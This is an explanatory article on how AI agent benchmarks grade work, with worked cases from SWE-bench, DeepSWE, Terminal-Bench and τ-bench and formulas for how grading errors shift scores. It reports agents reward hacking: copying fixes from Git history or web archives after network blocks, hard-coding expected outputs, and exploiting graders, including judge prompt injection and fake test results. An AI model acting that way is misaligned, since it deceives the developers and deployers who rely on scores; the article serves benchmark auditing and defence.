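# Auditing the evaluation harnesses of AI agents: case-by-case repair and systematic methods

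## What is an evaluation harness, and when is its verdict valid?

An evaluation harness is the software that gives an AI agent a task, runs the agent and determines whether it passed. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or operate a browser, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers collect tasks into benchmarks and report the share that an agent passes. Researchers use these scores to follow progress, and companies use them to decide which model to deploy, so wrong verdicts can mislead both.

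Wrong verdicts are common enough that researchers study them as a topic in their own right. Some harnesses fail good work because a test checks for the wrong result. Others pass bad work, and agents sometimes find ways to get bad work passed without anyone asking them to.

### One task, from instruction to score

Datacurve's *DeepSWE* is a benchmark of 113 programming tasks set in open-source projects. One of them, abs-stepped-slices, concerns ABS, a small scripting language. The agent has to extend the ABS interpreter, which is written in Go, so that slices accept a step, as they do in Python. `"abcdef"[::2]` must then return every second character, `"ace"`, and `[0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5][::-1]` must return the list reversed. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) use this task in *Who Grades the Agent?* to explain a harness they designed. Datacurve's original harness handles the task as follows.

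The task is stored as a folder in the Harbor task format, which comes from the team behind another benchmark, Terminal-Bench. The task's author supplies the folder's contents: an instruction, a recipe for building the environment, a set of tests, a reference solution, and a settings file that specifies the repository, the starting commit and the limits on the run. Shi (2026) explained in the talk *DeepSWE* that Datacurve's task authors are often maintainers or core contributors of the project. They keep the instruction short, at an average of 2,158 characters compared with 668 lines for the reference solution, because the benchmark partly measures whether the agent can work out where the changes belong.

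The agent sees the instruction and the inside of a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. For this task, the container holds the ABS source code. The tests and the reference solution stay outside.

A model only turns text into text, so it needs another program, the agent scaffold, to carry out its commands and give it tools, memory and a loop of actions. Datacurve ran its leaderboard with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that works with any model. Terminus 2, the scaffold that accompanies Terminal-Bench, is a simple example. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes how the model fills in a fixed form each turn with its analysis, plan, commands and whether the task is complete. The scaffold runs the commands in the container, cuts the output if it is too long, stops waiting after a time limit and returns the text to the model. On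 the ABS task, an agent would probably read the interpreter's source, change the code that handles slices, rebuild the program and try some expressions, but those trials don't count toward the verdict.

When the agent finishes, it commits its changes with Git. The harness extracts the commits as a patch (a list of added and removed lines) and applies it in a fresh container, so only the patch counts as the agent's work. Files added by the patch carry over, but programs still running in the old container and system tools the agent replaced there do not.

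Then the grader runs. For a coding task, the grader consists mostly of tests. Here, a Go test feeds `"abcdef"[::2]` to the modified interpreter and compares the result with `"ace"`. The grader doesn't use the reference solution, which Datacurve includes so that reviewers can check the task by hand.

The verdict is usually all or nothing. In the notation of *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), slightly simplified, each check *c* gives 1 or 0 on the final state *e* of the environment, and the verdict is the product:

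$$V(e) = c_1(e) \cdot c_2(e) \cdots c_n(e)$$

One failed check makes the product 0, so a single mistaken check can fail a correct solution. A faulty solution passes only if every check misses the fault or something interferes with all the checks at once.

Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the DeepSWE results, reports the share of scored attempts that pass. Each model attempts all 113 tasks four times, giving at most 452 scored attempts. Timeouts count as fails, but errors at the model's provider or in the infrastructure are excluded. If the grader for one task always gives the wrong verdict, the score shifts by 1/113, a little under 0.9 percentage points. The leaderboard also records pass@4, the rate at which at least one of four attempts passes, which magnifies rare errors. If an agent cannot solve a task but gets an undeserved pass in 10% of independent attempts, it will pass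 at least once in four attempts about 34% of the time.

### The harness and the scaffold

Pier, which Datacurve developed from Harbor, coordinates all this for DeepSWE. It starts the container and the scaffold, collects the patch, calls the grader and keeps the transcript, which records the agent's messages, actions and tool results. Pier and the task's environment and grader together make up the evaluation harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes the same distinction between the infrastructure that runs an evaluation from end to end and the system that lets a model act as an agent.

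The guide calls the second of these an "agent harness (or scaffold)", and other sources are no more consistent in their terms. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) opens with the complaint of a conference-goer who had asked what the two words mean and heard many conflicting explanations. Epoch AI writes of the "mini-SWE-agent harness" and means the scaffold. Houlamy and colleagues apply "harness" to Pier. A program's function identifies it more reliably than its label does. A scaffold helps the model act, and an evaluation harness sets the task and grades it. Harbor separates the two on the command line, where the user picks the dataset, the agent and the model with separate options.

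The scaffold affects the score, so a score describes a model and a scaffold together. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models with three scaffolds each on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Switching scaffolds changed a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points and the text consumed per solved task by a factor of up to 40.

A restrictive scaffold and a faulty grader can be hard to tell apart from an agent's score alone. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at the company then found ambiguous instructions, tasks whose random element made exact reproduction impossible, and a grader that rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". Anthropic fixed the bugs and switched to a less restrictive scaffold before reporting a new score of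 95%, so the 53-point gain can't be attributed to bad grading alone.

### Grading by running the agent's code

A fixed question-and-answer test is much easier to grade than an agent's task. In MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the grader compares the model's choice with an answer key. Keys contain mistakes, but the model can't change the key because it can only submit an answer.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points to two differences in agent tasks. The setup is more complex because it includes an environment and tools as well as a question, and the outcome has no fixed form. It may be a program, a set of edited files or a changed booking in a database. No answer key could list every correct version of the ABS interpreter, so the grader has to test the version it receives.

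To test an agent's work on most coding tasks, a grader has to run code that the agent wrote. One exception is a Terminal-Bench task that asks for the winning moves in a chess position, where the grader can read the moves from a file. The ABS task does require running the agent's code. Houlamy and colleagues observe that this code can still act for the agent after the agent has stopped working, by reporting false results or modifying the tests. Datacurve's fresh container helps because it doesn't carry over what the agent did to the old one, but the patch's own files are still present when the tests run.

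The agent's tools also create openings earlier, while it is still working. According to December 2025 guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, the ability to execute code gives an agent a very flexible way to interact with its environment, and therefore many new routes to solutions that nobody intended.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues reduce the soundness of an agent evaluation to two conditions. *Task validity* holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark sets out to measure. *Outcome validity* holds when the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent solved the task. When both hold, the chain closes:

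$$\text{ability} \iff \text{task solved} \iff \text{pass}$$

Outcome validity fails when the grader is too lax or too strict. If the ABS tests covered only strings, an interpreter that crashed on `[0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5][::-1]` could receive a *false pass*, a pass for work that does not solve the task. If a test called an internal function by the name the task's author chose, a correct interpreter that used another name would receive a *false fail*. Shi says DeepSWE's tests check visible behaviour and ignore private names to avoid such false fails.

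Failures of task validity come from the task's setup. If the container had no Go compiler, even an excellent agent could not build the interpreter, and its result would also be a false fail because it would not reflect the agent's ability. If the agent could read a file containing the expected value `"ace"`, it could write an interpreter that returns `"ace"` for that expression and get a false pass without understanding anything about interpreters.

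The two conditions can be hard to tell apart in practice. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, includes requests that an agent ought to refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that does nothing passes them. Zhu and colleagues introduce this as a failure of task validity and later list it among violations of their outcome checks. Either classification is reasonable. The phrase "if and only if" is also an idealisation, because the same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Anthropic's more practical criterion is that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on an attempt.

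An agent can earn a false pass without using a trick, as the one whose interpreter crashes on lists may have done. *Reward hacking* means earning a pass without doing the intended task. Examples include hard-coding `"ace"` and submitting a patch with an added file that prints a pass for every expected test. Houlamy and colleagues tried submissions of the second sort, and the benchmarks' native graders accepted them. The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a numerical reward and may raise it in ways its trainers did not want.

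*Cheating* means using methods that the task's rules exclude, whether or not they lead to a pass. If an agent broke through the container's network restrictions to look for a finished ABS patch, found none and failed the task, it would have cheated without hacking any reward.

Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define cheating differently. They count an attempt as cheating when the model solves a task by exploiting a gap between what the evaluator meant to measure and what the evaluator built. Under this definition, the failed network break-in is not cheating, since the model solved nothing, but the hard-coded `"ace"` is, even if no rule mentions it. They separate "solution contamination", where the model gets hold of the answer, from "grader gaming", where it exploits the scoring. Cheating rates from two organisations are hard to compare without knowing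 which definition each used.

### Repair when someone notices

Maintainers have mostly dealt with these defects one at a time, tracing an odd result to its cause and fixing it, as happened with CORE-Bench. Datacurve's engineers had seen models on another benchmark search a project's Git history for the finished solution, so version 1.1 of DeepSWE removes the later commits. A repaired benchmark can still need further repair. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks, in an attempt to remove impossible tasks from the original SWE-bench. In February 2026, OpenAI reported two major problems in the Verified set and judged it no longer suitable for measuring frontier models.

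People disagree about whether case-by-case repair is good enough. It limits effort to defects that have shown up, and some measurements suggest that the damage done before they are fixed is small. Hamin and Edelman searched their centre's past transcripts and found successful cheating in 0.3% of logs or less in each category they reported for two well-known benchmarks, but in 4.8% of logs for an internal set of hacking tasks. These figures are lower bounds on the true rate of successful cheating.

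In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) want maintainers to search for flaws before any agent exploits them, because they think monitoring comes too late and misses too much. Their automated attacker reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks. That result shows what a program built to break benchmarks can do, but not what agents do when asked to fix a bug. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly more capable models are closing the gap between the two. In June 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR detected and counted those attempts.

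## What goes wrong in a harness, and how does it change scores?

Two groups published classifications of harness defects in May 2026. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, asked whether a competent person could pass each task fairly, so their three categories capture many ways good work can fail. Wang, Li and colleagues, who named their automated attacker BenchJack, asked how an agent could pass without doing the task, and their eight classes cover ways bad work can pass.

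### Defects in the task

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues sort defects into three categories. An *instruction* defect is missing, unclear or incorrect information that the agent needs to pass. An *environment* defect is a conflict between the instruction and the container, such as a missing tool or file. An *evaluation* defect makes the grader reject valid solutions, accept wrong ones or compare the work with a wrong answer.

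Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, has examples of all three. In install-windows-3.11, the agent has to run an old version of Windows inside QEMU, a program that imitates a whole computer, and let other programs send it keystrokes. QEMU offers several channels for this, but the test tries only one, a socket file at a path that isn't given in the instruction. An agent could therefore fail because it set up working keyboard control through a different channel or path.

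The environment example is extract-moves-from-video, which relied on a live YouTube address. If YouTube took the video down or blocked the request, no agent could do the task. The maintainers later proposed putting the video in the container. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, where changes to public websites had broken 13 of the 46 problems in the Chrome section.

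In the caffe-cifar-10 task, the agent has to build Caffe, a machine-learning library. Two common tools, `make` and `cmake`, can do this, but the test accepted only builds made with `make`. KernelBench, which tests code written for graphics processors, passed incorrect programs. Its grader ran each program on random numbers but never varied the input's shape or memory layout, so it missed programs that would break on other shapes. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

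To distinguish defective tasks from hard ones, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues imagine giving the instruction alone to five experienced developers. The task is defective if most of them would write solutions that the tests reject, but not if they understand what it requires and simply find it difficult.

The axes overlap. The hidden socket path counts as an instruction defect, but in build-pmars, another Terminal-Bench 2 task, the tests require a directory layout that the instruction doesn't, and that counts as an evaluation defect. A maintainer could fix either one by stating the requirement in the instruction or by relaxing the test. The number of defects on each axis therefore depends partly on the judgement of whoever sorted them.

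The direction of the error is easier to establish. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues counted 21 defects in one round of repairs proposed by the Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers: ten in instructions, seven in evaluation and four in environments. Nearly all of them would cause good work to fail. The clearest exception is the fix-git task, where leftover files in the container made cheating possible.

### Eight flaws that let bad work pass

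Wang, Li and colleagues built their list by reviewing reported cases of reward hacking and tracing each to a root cause. Most of the causes involve the *trust boundary*, the line between what the agent can influence and what the grader relies on.

Some flaws give the agent too much access. In an *isolation failure*, the agent and the grader share an environment or even a running program, so the agent's changes can affect the grading. *Answers shipped with the test* means the agent can reach the reference solution from where it works, on disk or through a public download. NetArena, a network management benchmark, kept all 5,000 questions and answers for one of its applications in a public code repository. *Excessive permissions* are powers the task doesn't require, such as administrator rights, write access to the host machine or unrestricted internet access.

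Other flaws arise when the grader handles what the agent submits. *Remote code execution into the evaluator* occurs when the grader runs or interprets the agent's data as code with the grader's privileges. Even if a grader has to run the agent's code, that code shouldn't be able to reach the part that decides the verdict. Unlike an isolation failure, this flaw can exist even when the grader is on a separate machine. *Trusting untrusted output* is a broader flaw in which the grader accepts a signal, such as a test log or a file containing the score, that the agent could have written or altered. *LLM-judge prompt injection* affects benchmarks in which a language model does the grading. If the harness pastes the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins and ends, the judge may follow text in the answer as if it were grading instructions.

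The last two classes are weak checks. *Weak string matching* accepts any answer that contains the expected words, whatever else is in it. An *evaluation logic gap* is a difference between what the code checks and what its author meant to check. In MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the grader returns no score if the scoring function crashes, and later code doesn't count a missing score as a failure.

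These classes also overlap. SWE-bench Verified is the paper's example of an isolation failure, but the paper's table of major flaws lists it under trusting untrusted output. Both labels fit because the tests run in the same container as the agent's patch and the grader accepts the results from that container. Flaws can also combine. Internet access may be harmless when nothing useful is online, but it becomes a leak once someone publishes the answers.

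A flaw's effect on the score depends more on how many tasks it affects than on its class. Most of the flaws that BenchJack reported affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. A flaw in one task barely changes the score, while a flaw in the parts of the harness that all tasks share can let an agent pass every task it is unable to solve. Isolation failures and trust in untrusted output often affect the whole benchmark, and each was a major flaw in four of the ten benchmarks in the study. Judge injection and excessive permissions were not the major flaw in any of them, though excessive permissions make the other flaws worse.

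### A false pass that nobody sought

Some harnesses wrongly pass agents that are not trying to exploit them. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, and can change records in a database. On most tasks, the grader compares the final database with the one that correct service would have produced.

Agents should refuse the request in 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In these tasks, the correct final database is the same as the initial one. In the talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu contrasted two agents asked to refund a non-refundable ticket. One looks up the ticket, sees that the fare rules exclude a refund and refuses, while the other returns an empty response. Both pass because they leave the database unchanged.

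An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high, which scored 35%. The do-nothing agent gets this score without any strategy or exploit. An agent that crashed before reading the customer's message would leave the database in the same state.

The 38 points don't apply to other agents, because the number of false passes on these tasks depends on how each agent behaves. An agent that investigates and then refuses the refund has earned its pass, and one that wrongly grants it fails. The final database isn't enough to identify the false passes, so a grader would also have to check what the agent looked up or told the customer.

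To catch this flaw before release, Wang, Li and colleagues recommend running an agent that gives empty responses on every task. They treat any task on which it scores above zero as having an evaluation logic gap. Zhu and colleagues want developers to publish a trivial agent's score next to those of real agents. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports that earlier work also found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench, which τ-Bench Verified corrected.

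### From error rates to a score

Suppose a model would solve a share *s* of a benchmark's tasks if every task were sound. The false-fail rate, *r*, is the share of those tasks on which it gets a fail anyway. The false-pass rate, *a*, is the share of the tasks it can't solve on which it gets a pass.

The tasks it can solve contribute *s*(1 − *r*) to its score, because a share *r* of them is lost. The tasks it can't solve make up 1 − *s* of the benchmark, and they contribute (1 − *s*)*a*. Together these give

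$$\text{observed score} = s(1-r) + (1-s)a$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) use the same formula for language models that act as judges. They use the medical-testing terms sensitivity, which is 1 − *r* for the judge, and specificity, which is 1 − *a*. The algebra doesn't depend on the grader being a model, so the formula applies equally to a set of tests.

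If a benchmark has *r* = 0.10, a model that never gets a false pass scores 0.90 × *s*, so even a perfect model scores only 90%. If *r* is 0.10 because a tenth of the tasks are impossible to pass honestly, any score above 90% must include false passes.

On this benchmark, Model A might solve 60% of the tasks and get a false pass on 40% of the rest, perhaps because it has learned to exploit the grader. Model B might solve 70% and get a false pass on only 2% of the rest.

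$$\text{A: } 0.60 \times 0.90 + 0.40 \times 0.40 = 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70$$

$$\text{B: } 0.70 \times 0.90 + 0.30 \times 0.02 = 0.63 + 0.006 = 0.636$$

Model A is 10 points worse but finishes 6.4 points ahead. Any false-pass rate above 24% would put it in front, so it doesn't need the 40% used in this example. The example may understate the advantage, because an agent that can force a pass can also do so on tasks where the grader would have wrongly rejected its work. If Model A avoided all its false fails this way, it would score 76%.

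The false-fail rate applies to the tasks a model can solve, which may not resemble the benchmark as a whole. In OSWorld's Chrome section, 13 of the 46 problems (28%) are broken, and Zhu and colleagues found that these lowered one leading open-source agent's score by 28 points. This means the agent could have solved essentially all of the broken problems. An agent that could solve only half of them would have lost about 14 points.

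### When the ranking survives

If both models have the same *r* and *a*, subtracting one score from the other gives

$$\text{observed gap} = (1 - r - a) \times \text{true gap}$$

If the grader is better than chance, the factor in brackets is positive and the better model stays ahead. With *r* = 0.10 and *a* = 0.02 for both models, the true gap of 10 points becomes 8.8. Raising *a* to 0.40 for both gives scores of 70% and 75%, a gap of 5 points. On a benchmark with few tasks, chance can reverse a 5-point gap more easily than a 10-point one.

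Some measured defects shift scores but mostly preserve the order of the models. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) examined medical benchmarks whose scoring rubrics bundled criteria. Splitting the bundles lowered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 54.2% to 51.7% on HealthBench Professional and moved other models by about one to three points, but the six models in the main comparison kept their order under both graders. When the study added a seventh model on a smaller set of conversations, two models 0.3 points apart swapped places under one grader. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) likewise found that changing the grader's model family shifted scores but not their order. A fixed pass mark would still give wrong results after such a shift, and the paper recommends recalibrating thresholds whenever the grader changes.

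This protection is lost when the two models have different error rates. The observed gap then includes the difference between their false passes, (1 − *s*)*a* for each model, which can outweigh the difference in ability. Flaws that an agent has to exploit are especially likely to cause this because models differ in whether they find and use them. In the example above, both models have the same grader, and the reversal comes entirely from how much each one exploits it.

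The rates can differ without any exploitation, as τ-bench's empty agent shows. Fiedler measured another case, in which language models judged answers to MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. On biology questions, one judge's value of 1 − *r* − *a* was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. On mathematics, where the same judge did better, the models' true accuracies were 0.3 points apart, but its raw verdicts reversed their order and put them 4.6 points apart.

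Real leaderboards show both effects. Zhu reported that 24% of the ranks in the top 50 of SWE-bench Verified changed after better tests were added to catch wrong patches that had been passing. When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed every task their auditor had flagged from the same benchmark, every entry in the new top 15 gained 10 to 14 points. The first three kept their places, while two others that had started 2 points apart moved eight places in opposite directions. Part of the gain may not come from removing defects, since removing tasks that most models fail raises scores even if those tasks are merely hard.

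### Correcting a score

Anyone who knows both error rates can turn the formula round and estimate the true solve rate:

$$s = \frac{\text{observed score} - a}{1 - r - a}$$

Each model's score has to be corrected with error rates measured on that model. Suppose an evaluator measures *r* = 0.10 and *a* = 0.02 on Model B and uses them to correct both models' scores. The correction rightly raises Model B's score from 63.6% to 70%, but it also raises Model A's from 70% to 77%, although Model A can solve only 60% of the tasks. Model A's false lead grows from 6.4 points to more than 7. Fiedler found a similar reversal in the MMLU-Pro data, where a comparison corrected with one shared set of error rates favoured the weaker model and nothing in its confidence interval indicated a problem.

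How much an error rate changes a score also depends on what the rate is a share of. BIRD tests whether agents can translate questions into database queries, and 11.65% of its reference queries were wrong in a checked sample. In a worked example of good reporting, Zhu and colleagues assume that 11.65% of passes and 11.65% of fails are wrong verdicts, which lowers the leading system's score from 74.9% to about 69%. If 11.65% is instead the share of right answers that fail and of wrong answers that pass (*r* and *a*), the same observed score implies a true rate of about 82%. The second reading seems more realistic, because a right answer will usually fail against a wrong reference query and a wrong answer will seldom match it. If no wrong answers pass, the estimate rises to 85%.

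### Near the top of the scale

False fails lower a model's score by *s* × *r*, where *s* is the model's true success rate and *r* is the share of correct attempts the grader rejects. False passes raise the score by (1 − *s*) × *a*, where *a* is the share of incorrect attempts the grader accepts. As *s* rises, the first amount grows and the second shrinks towards zero, and the two cancel when *s* equals *a*/(*a* + *r*). In an example from Lee and colleagues, with *a* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1, the grader overstates the score of every model whose true rate is below 75% and understates the score of every model above it.

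The effect on the remaining fails is larger still. The table uses *r* = 0.10 and *a* = 0.02 throughout.

| True solve rate | Observed score | Share of fails that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.4% | 4% |
| 60% | 54.8% | 13% |
| 90% | 81.2% | 48% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 91% |

About one in 24 of the weakest model's fails here would be false, compared with nine in ten of the strongest model's. The harness would also hide most of the progress between the last two rows, where the true failure rate drops tenfold, from 10% to 1%, but the observed rate drops only from about 19% to 11%.

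A benchmark in this state can seem to leave room for better models when most of the remaining lost points come from its own errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined apparent mistakes on physics benchmarks and separated real model errors from *grader errors*, such as rejecting a correct formula written in an equivalent form, and *benchmark errors*, such as a wrong reference solution or a missing assumption. The paper concluded that, after regrading, leading physics benchmarks were nearly saturated.

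## How are failures repaired case by case?

Maintainers rarely know a benchmark's error rates, so they can seldom correct its scores with a formula. Instead, they fix the defects they learn about, and people keep using the benchmark.

### The usual repairs

The smallest repair changes a single task. In one task from SWE-bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks, the agent has to make a security scanner called vuls list the applications installed on a Mac. A hidden test includes an application whose name the scanner can't read, stored in a folder named `Sample.app`, and passes only if the scanner reports `Sample`. Agents reported `Sample.app` because the instruction didn't tell them to drop `.app`. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) added the missing rule to the instruction. Five systems then solved the task, which none had solved before.

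They could have made the test accept both names instead, and maintainers disagree about whether to change the test or the instruction. Dan and colleagues refuse to edit a hidden test to fit an instruction, because they think a weaker test changes what the benchmark measures. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs to Terminal-Bench that more often loosen the test, and argues that an instruction gives away part of the solution if it spells out what the grader checks for. The choice hardly matters for a file ending, but it matters when a test depends on how the reference solution happens to be written, since no instruction could state that without giving the solution away. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks with such tests.

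Some repairs change only the environment. Maintainers raise a memory limit that was too low for a correct solution, or store a copy of a file that the task previously downloaded. If the answers have leaked, maintainers delete them from the container or block access to them.

Maintainers can also withdraw a result. Datacurve retracted scores on its own DeepSWE benchmark after its testers leaked an answer to a model through Git history, according to Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself*. A withdrawal corrects the leaderboard, but later agents can use the same leak unless someone also fixes it.

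Adding a prohibition to the prompt takes even less work, since the harness stays as it is. When faults accumulate, maintainers may release a new version of the whole benchmark. If maintainers or main users lose confidence in the benchmark, they retire it. The SWE-bench family has been through almost all of these steps.

### SWE-bench and its Verified subset

Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023. Each task comes from a problem that someone reported, and developers later fixed, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix. The grader then runs two groups of tests, which the agent never sees. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works. The full set has 2,294 tasks, according to *UTBoost* (2025), a study of the benchmark's tests.

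The tests came from the developers' own fixes and weren't written to judge other people's solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* described many as overly specific and some as unrelated to the reported problem. OpenAI hired 93 professional developers to screen 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task independently. In August 2024, it released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that had passed the screening. The screening removed bad tasks without repairing any, which is quicker than rewriting them but leaves a smaller benchmark.

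The next fault was in the containers, which the reviewers had not been asked to judge. Each container held a Git repository set back to a point before the fix. Later commits were still in it, so an agent could find the fix in the history and copy it. A user reported this on the project's GitHub page in 2025. The maintainers already had code to remove the later history, but it had missed some, so they patched the code.

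In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems, and the faulty tests rejected correct solutions.

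In one problem, from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the description never mentions. OpenAI called such tests "narrow" and found them in 35.5% of the audited problems. Another 18.8% had "wide" tests, which check for behaviour the description never requested. For example, a problem from sympy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

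Wide tests also fail good work, although the word "wide" may suggest that they are lenient. OpenAI has since replaced both names, and now writes of overly strict tests and underspecified prompts. The 59.4% refers to the 138 audited problems, so it amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applied it to the whole benchmark. The true number of flawed problems may be higher, because OpenAI audited only those that o3 often failed. That selection also made the audit a poor way to find wrong work that passes. Some wrong work does pass on Verified, since better tests changed the order of its leaderboard, but the 59.4% doesn't measure this.

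If none of the 82 problems could be passed honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Some models could still pass such problems because they had seen the fixes in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled from release notes that Django had added the parameter in version 4.1. Memory of a project's history can therefore give one model a lower false-fail rate than another.

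Maintainers can rewrite a bad test, but they can't remove a published fix from a model that has already learned it. When OpenAI prompted models from three companies for details of the tasks, all of them reproduced some fixes or descriptions from memory. OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified, but it could not make others stop using Verified. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and still publishes results, using the 484 tasks that work on its infrastructure.

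### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced the benchmark in September as a harder test that models were less likely to have seen in training. Its public set has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Scale AI described every task as human-verified, and no model scored above 25% in the launch tests. The benchmark soon replaced SWE-bench Verified in other people's reporting as well. For example, the Center for AI Safety switched its public dashboard to Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

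Users reported in 2025 that the repositories in SWE-bench Pro's containers also included later commits, but the leak was still there when Poolside, a company that develops coding models, came across it in a training run. Adams, Patankar and Martin recount in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* how a version of the company's Laguna M.1 model gained about 20 points on SWE-bench Pro over one weekend. Its score of roughly 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models.

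The team became suspicious because no other benchmark showed the same jump. In one transcript, the agent searched all branches of the project's history for a term from the task, found the commit with the fix and printed it in full. The team deleted the later history from the containers and sent the repair to Scale AI and to Harbor, whose software many people use to run the benchmark. They also found the leak in Multi-SWE-bench and a smaller one in SWE-bench Multilingual. The original benchmark's maintainers had already fixed the same mistake, but it remained in related benchmarks because nobody had checked them for it.

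Once the project's history was gone, agents tried to download the project from GitHub. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the harness needed it to install software, and agents had legitimate reasons to read the source code of libraries there. Even with GitHub blocked, some agents looked for the solution in web archives and package registries. Poolside then added a sentence to the prompt telling agents not to use online solutions or copy from the project's history. In early tests, this reduced the reward hacking but didn't end it.

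Adams and colleagues conclude that changes to a benchmark can't stop agents from finding published solutions as long as they have network access. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain found a similar leak on SWE-bench Pro, where one model had retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successful runs.

The tasks had faults too. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, five months after making it. By then the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which both software agents and engineers then reviewed. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken and the engineers judged 249 broken, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Most of the fault categories again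 concerned correct work that was marked as failing, but this audit also counted tests that checked too little and could pass an incomplete fix. Engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

Two groups then published repaired versions within about a month of each other. Zheng, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, closed the leaks and corrected 102 tasks, starting from problems that people had already reported. Closing the leaks cut GLM-5.2's score from 78.8% to 57.3%, and correcting the tasks then raised it to 59.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed within a point of 50% throughout. GLM-5.2 still ranked higher after both repairs, but its lead fell from 29 points to less than 10.

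Scale AI's own repair, which Dan and colleagues carried out with the company Reflection AI, went much further. They reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, which leaves 642 in SWE-bench Pro V2. Of the repairs, 223 changed only grading files, for example to stop a script from running a project's entire test suite, so the 480 repaired or discarded tasks are not a count of broken ones. The review was a systematic audit in which 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the 200 tasks that automated checks had flagged, or about two hours per task. V2 also blocks the agent's network access to everything except the model, which is possible because SWE-bench tasks can be solved offline.

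SWE-bench Pro is now a much sounder benchmark, but the best models pass almost all of it. Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the V2 tasks, failing only four. None of the tasks is impossible, since each has been solved by at least one of the leading systems. Dan and colleagues argue that V2 is still useful for comparing weaker or cheaper models, which score as low as 87.2%. They also selected 51 hard tasks on which the systems score between 52.9% and 98.0%, though even these don't separate the top four. The repair also can't undo any memorisation, since the projects and their fixes are older than the models.

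### Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1

Terminal-Bench is a more favourable example of repair. When version 2.0 was released in November 2025, Terminal-Bench (2025) acknowledged that users had found several problems in the first version. One task required the agent to download a video from YouTube, whose bot defences changed so often that a solution might work one day and fail the next.

Each of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 received about three hours of human review, along with checks by language models and deliberate attempts to cheat the tests. Within months, users had filed more than 50 defect reports. One of the faulty tasks, extract-moves-from-video, depended on YouTube, a problem the team already knew about from version 1.0.

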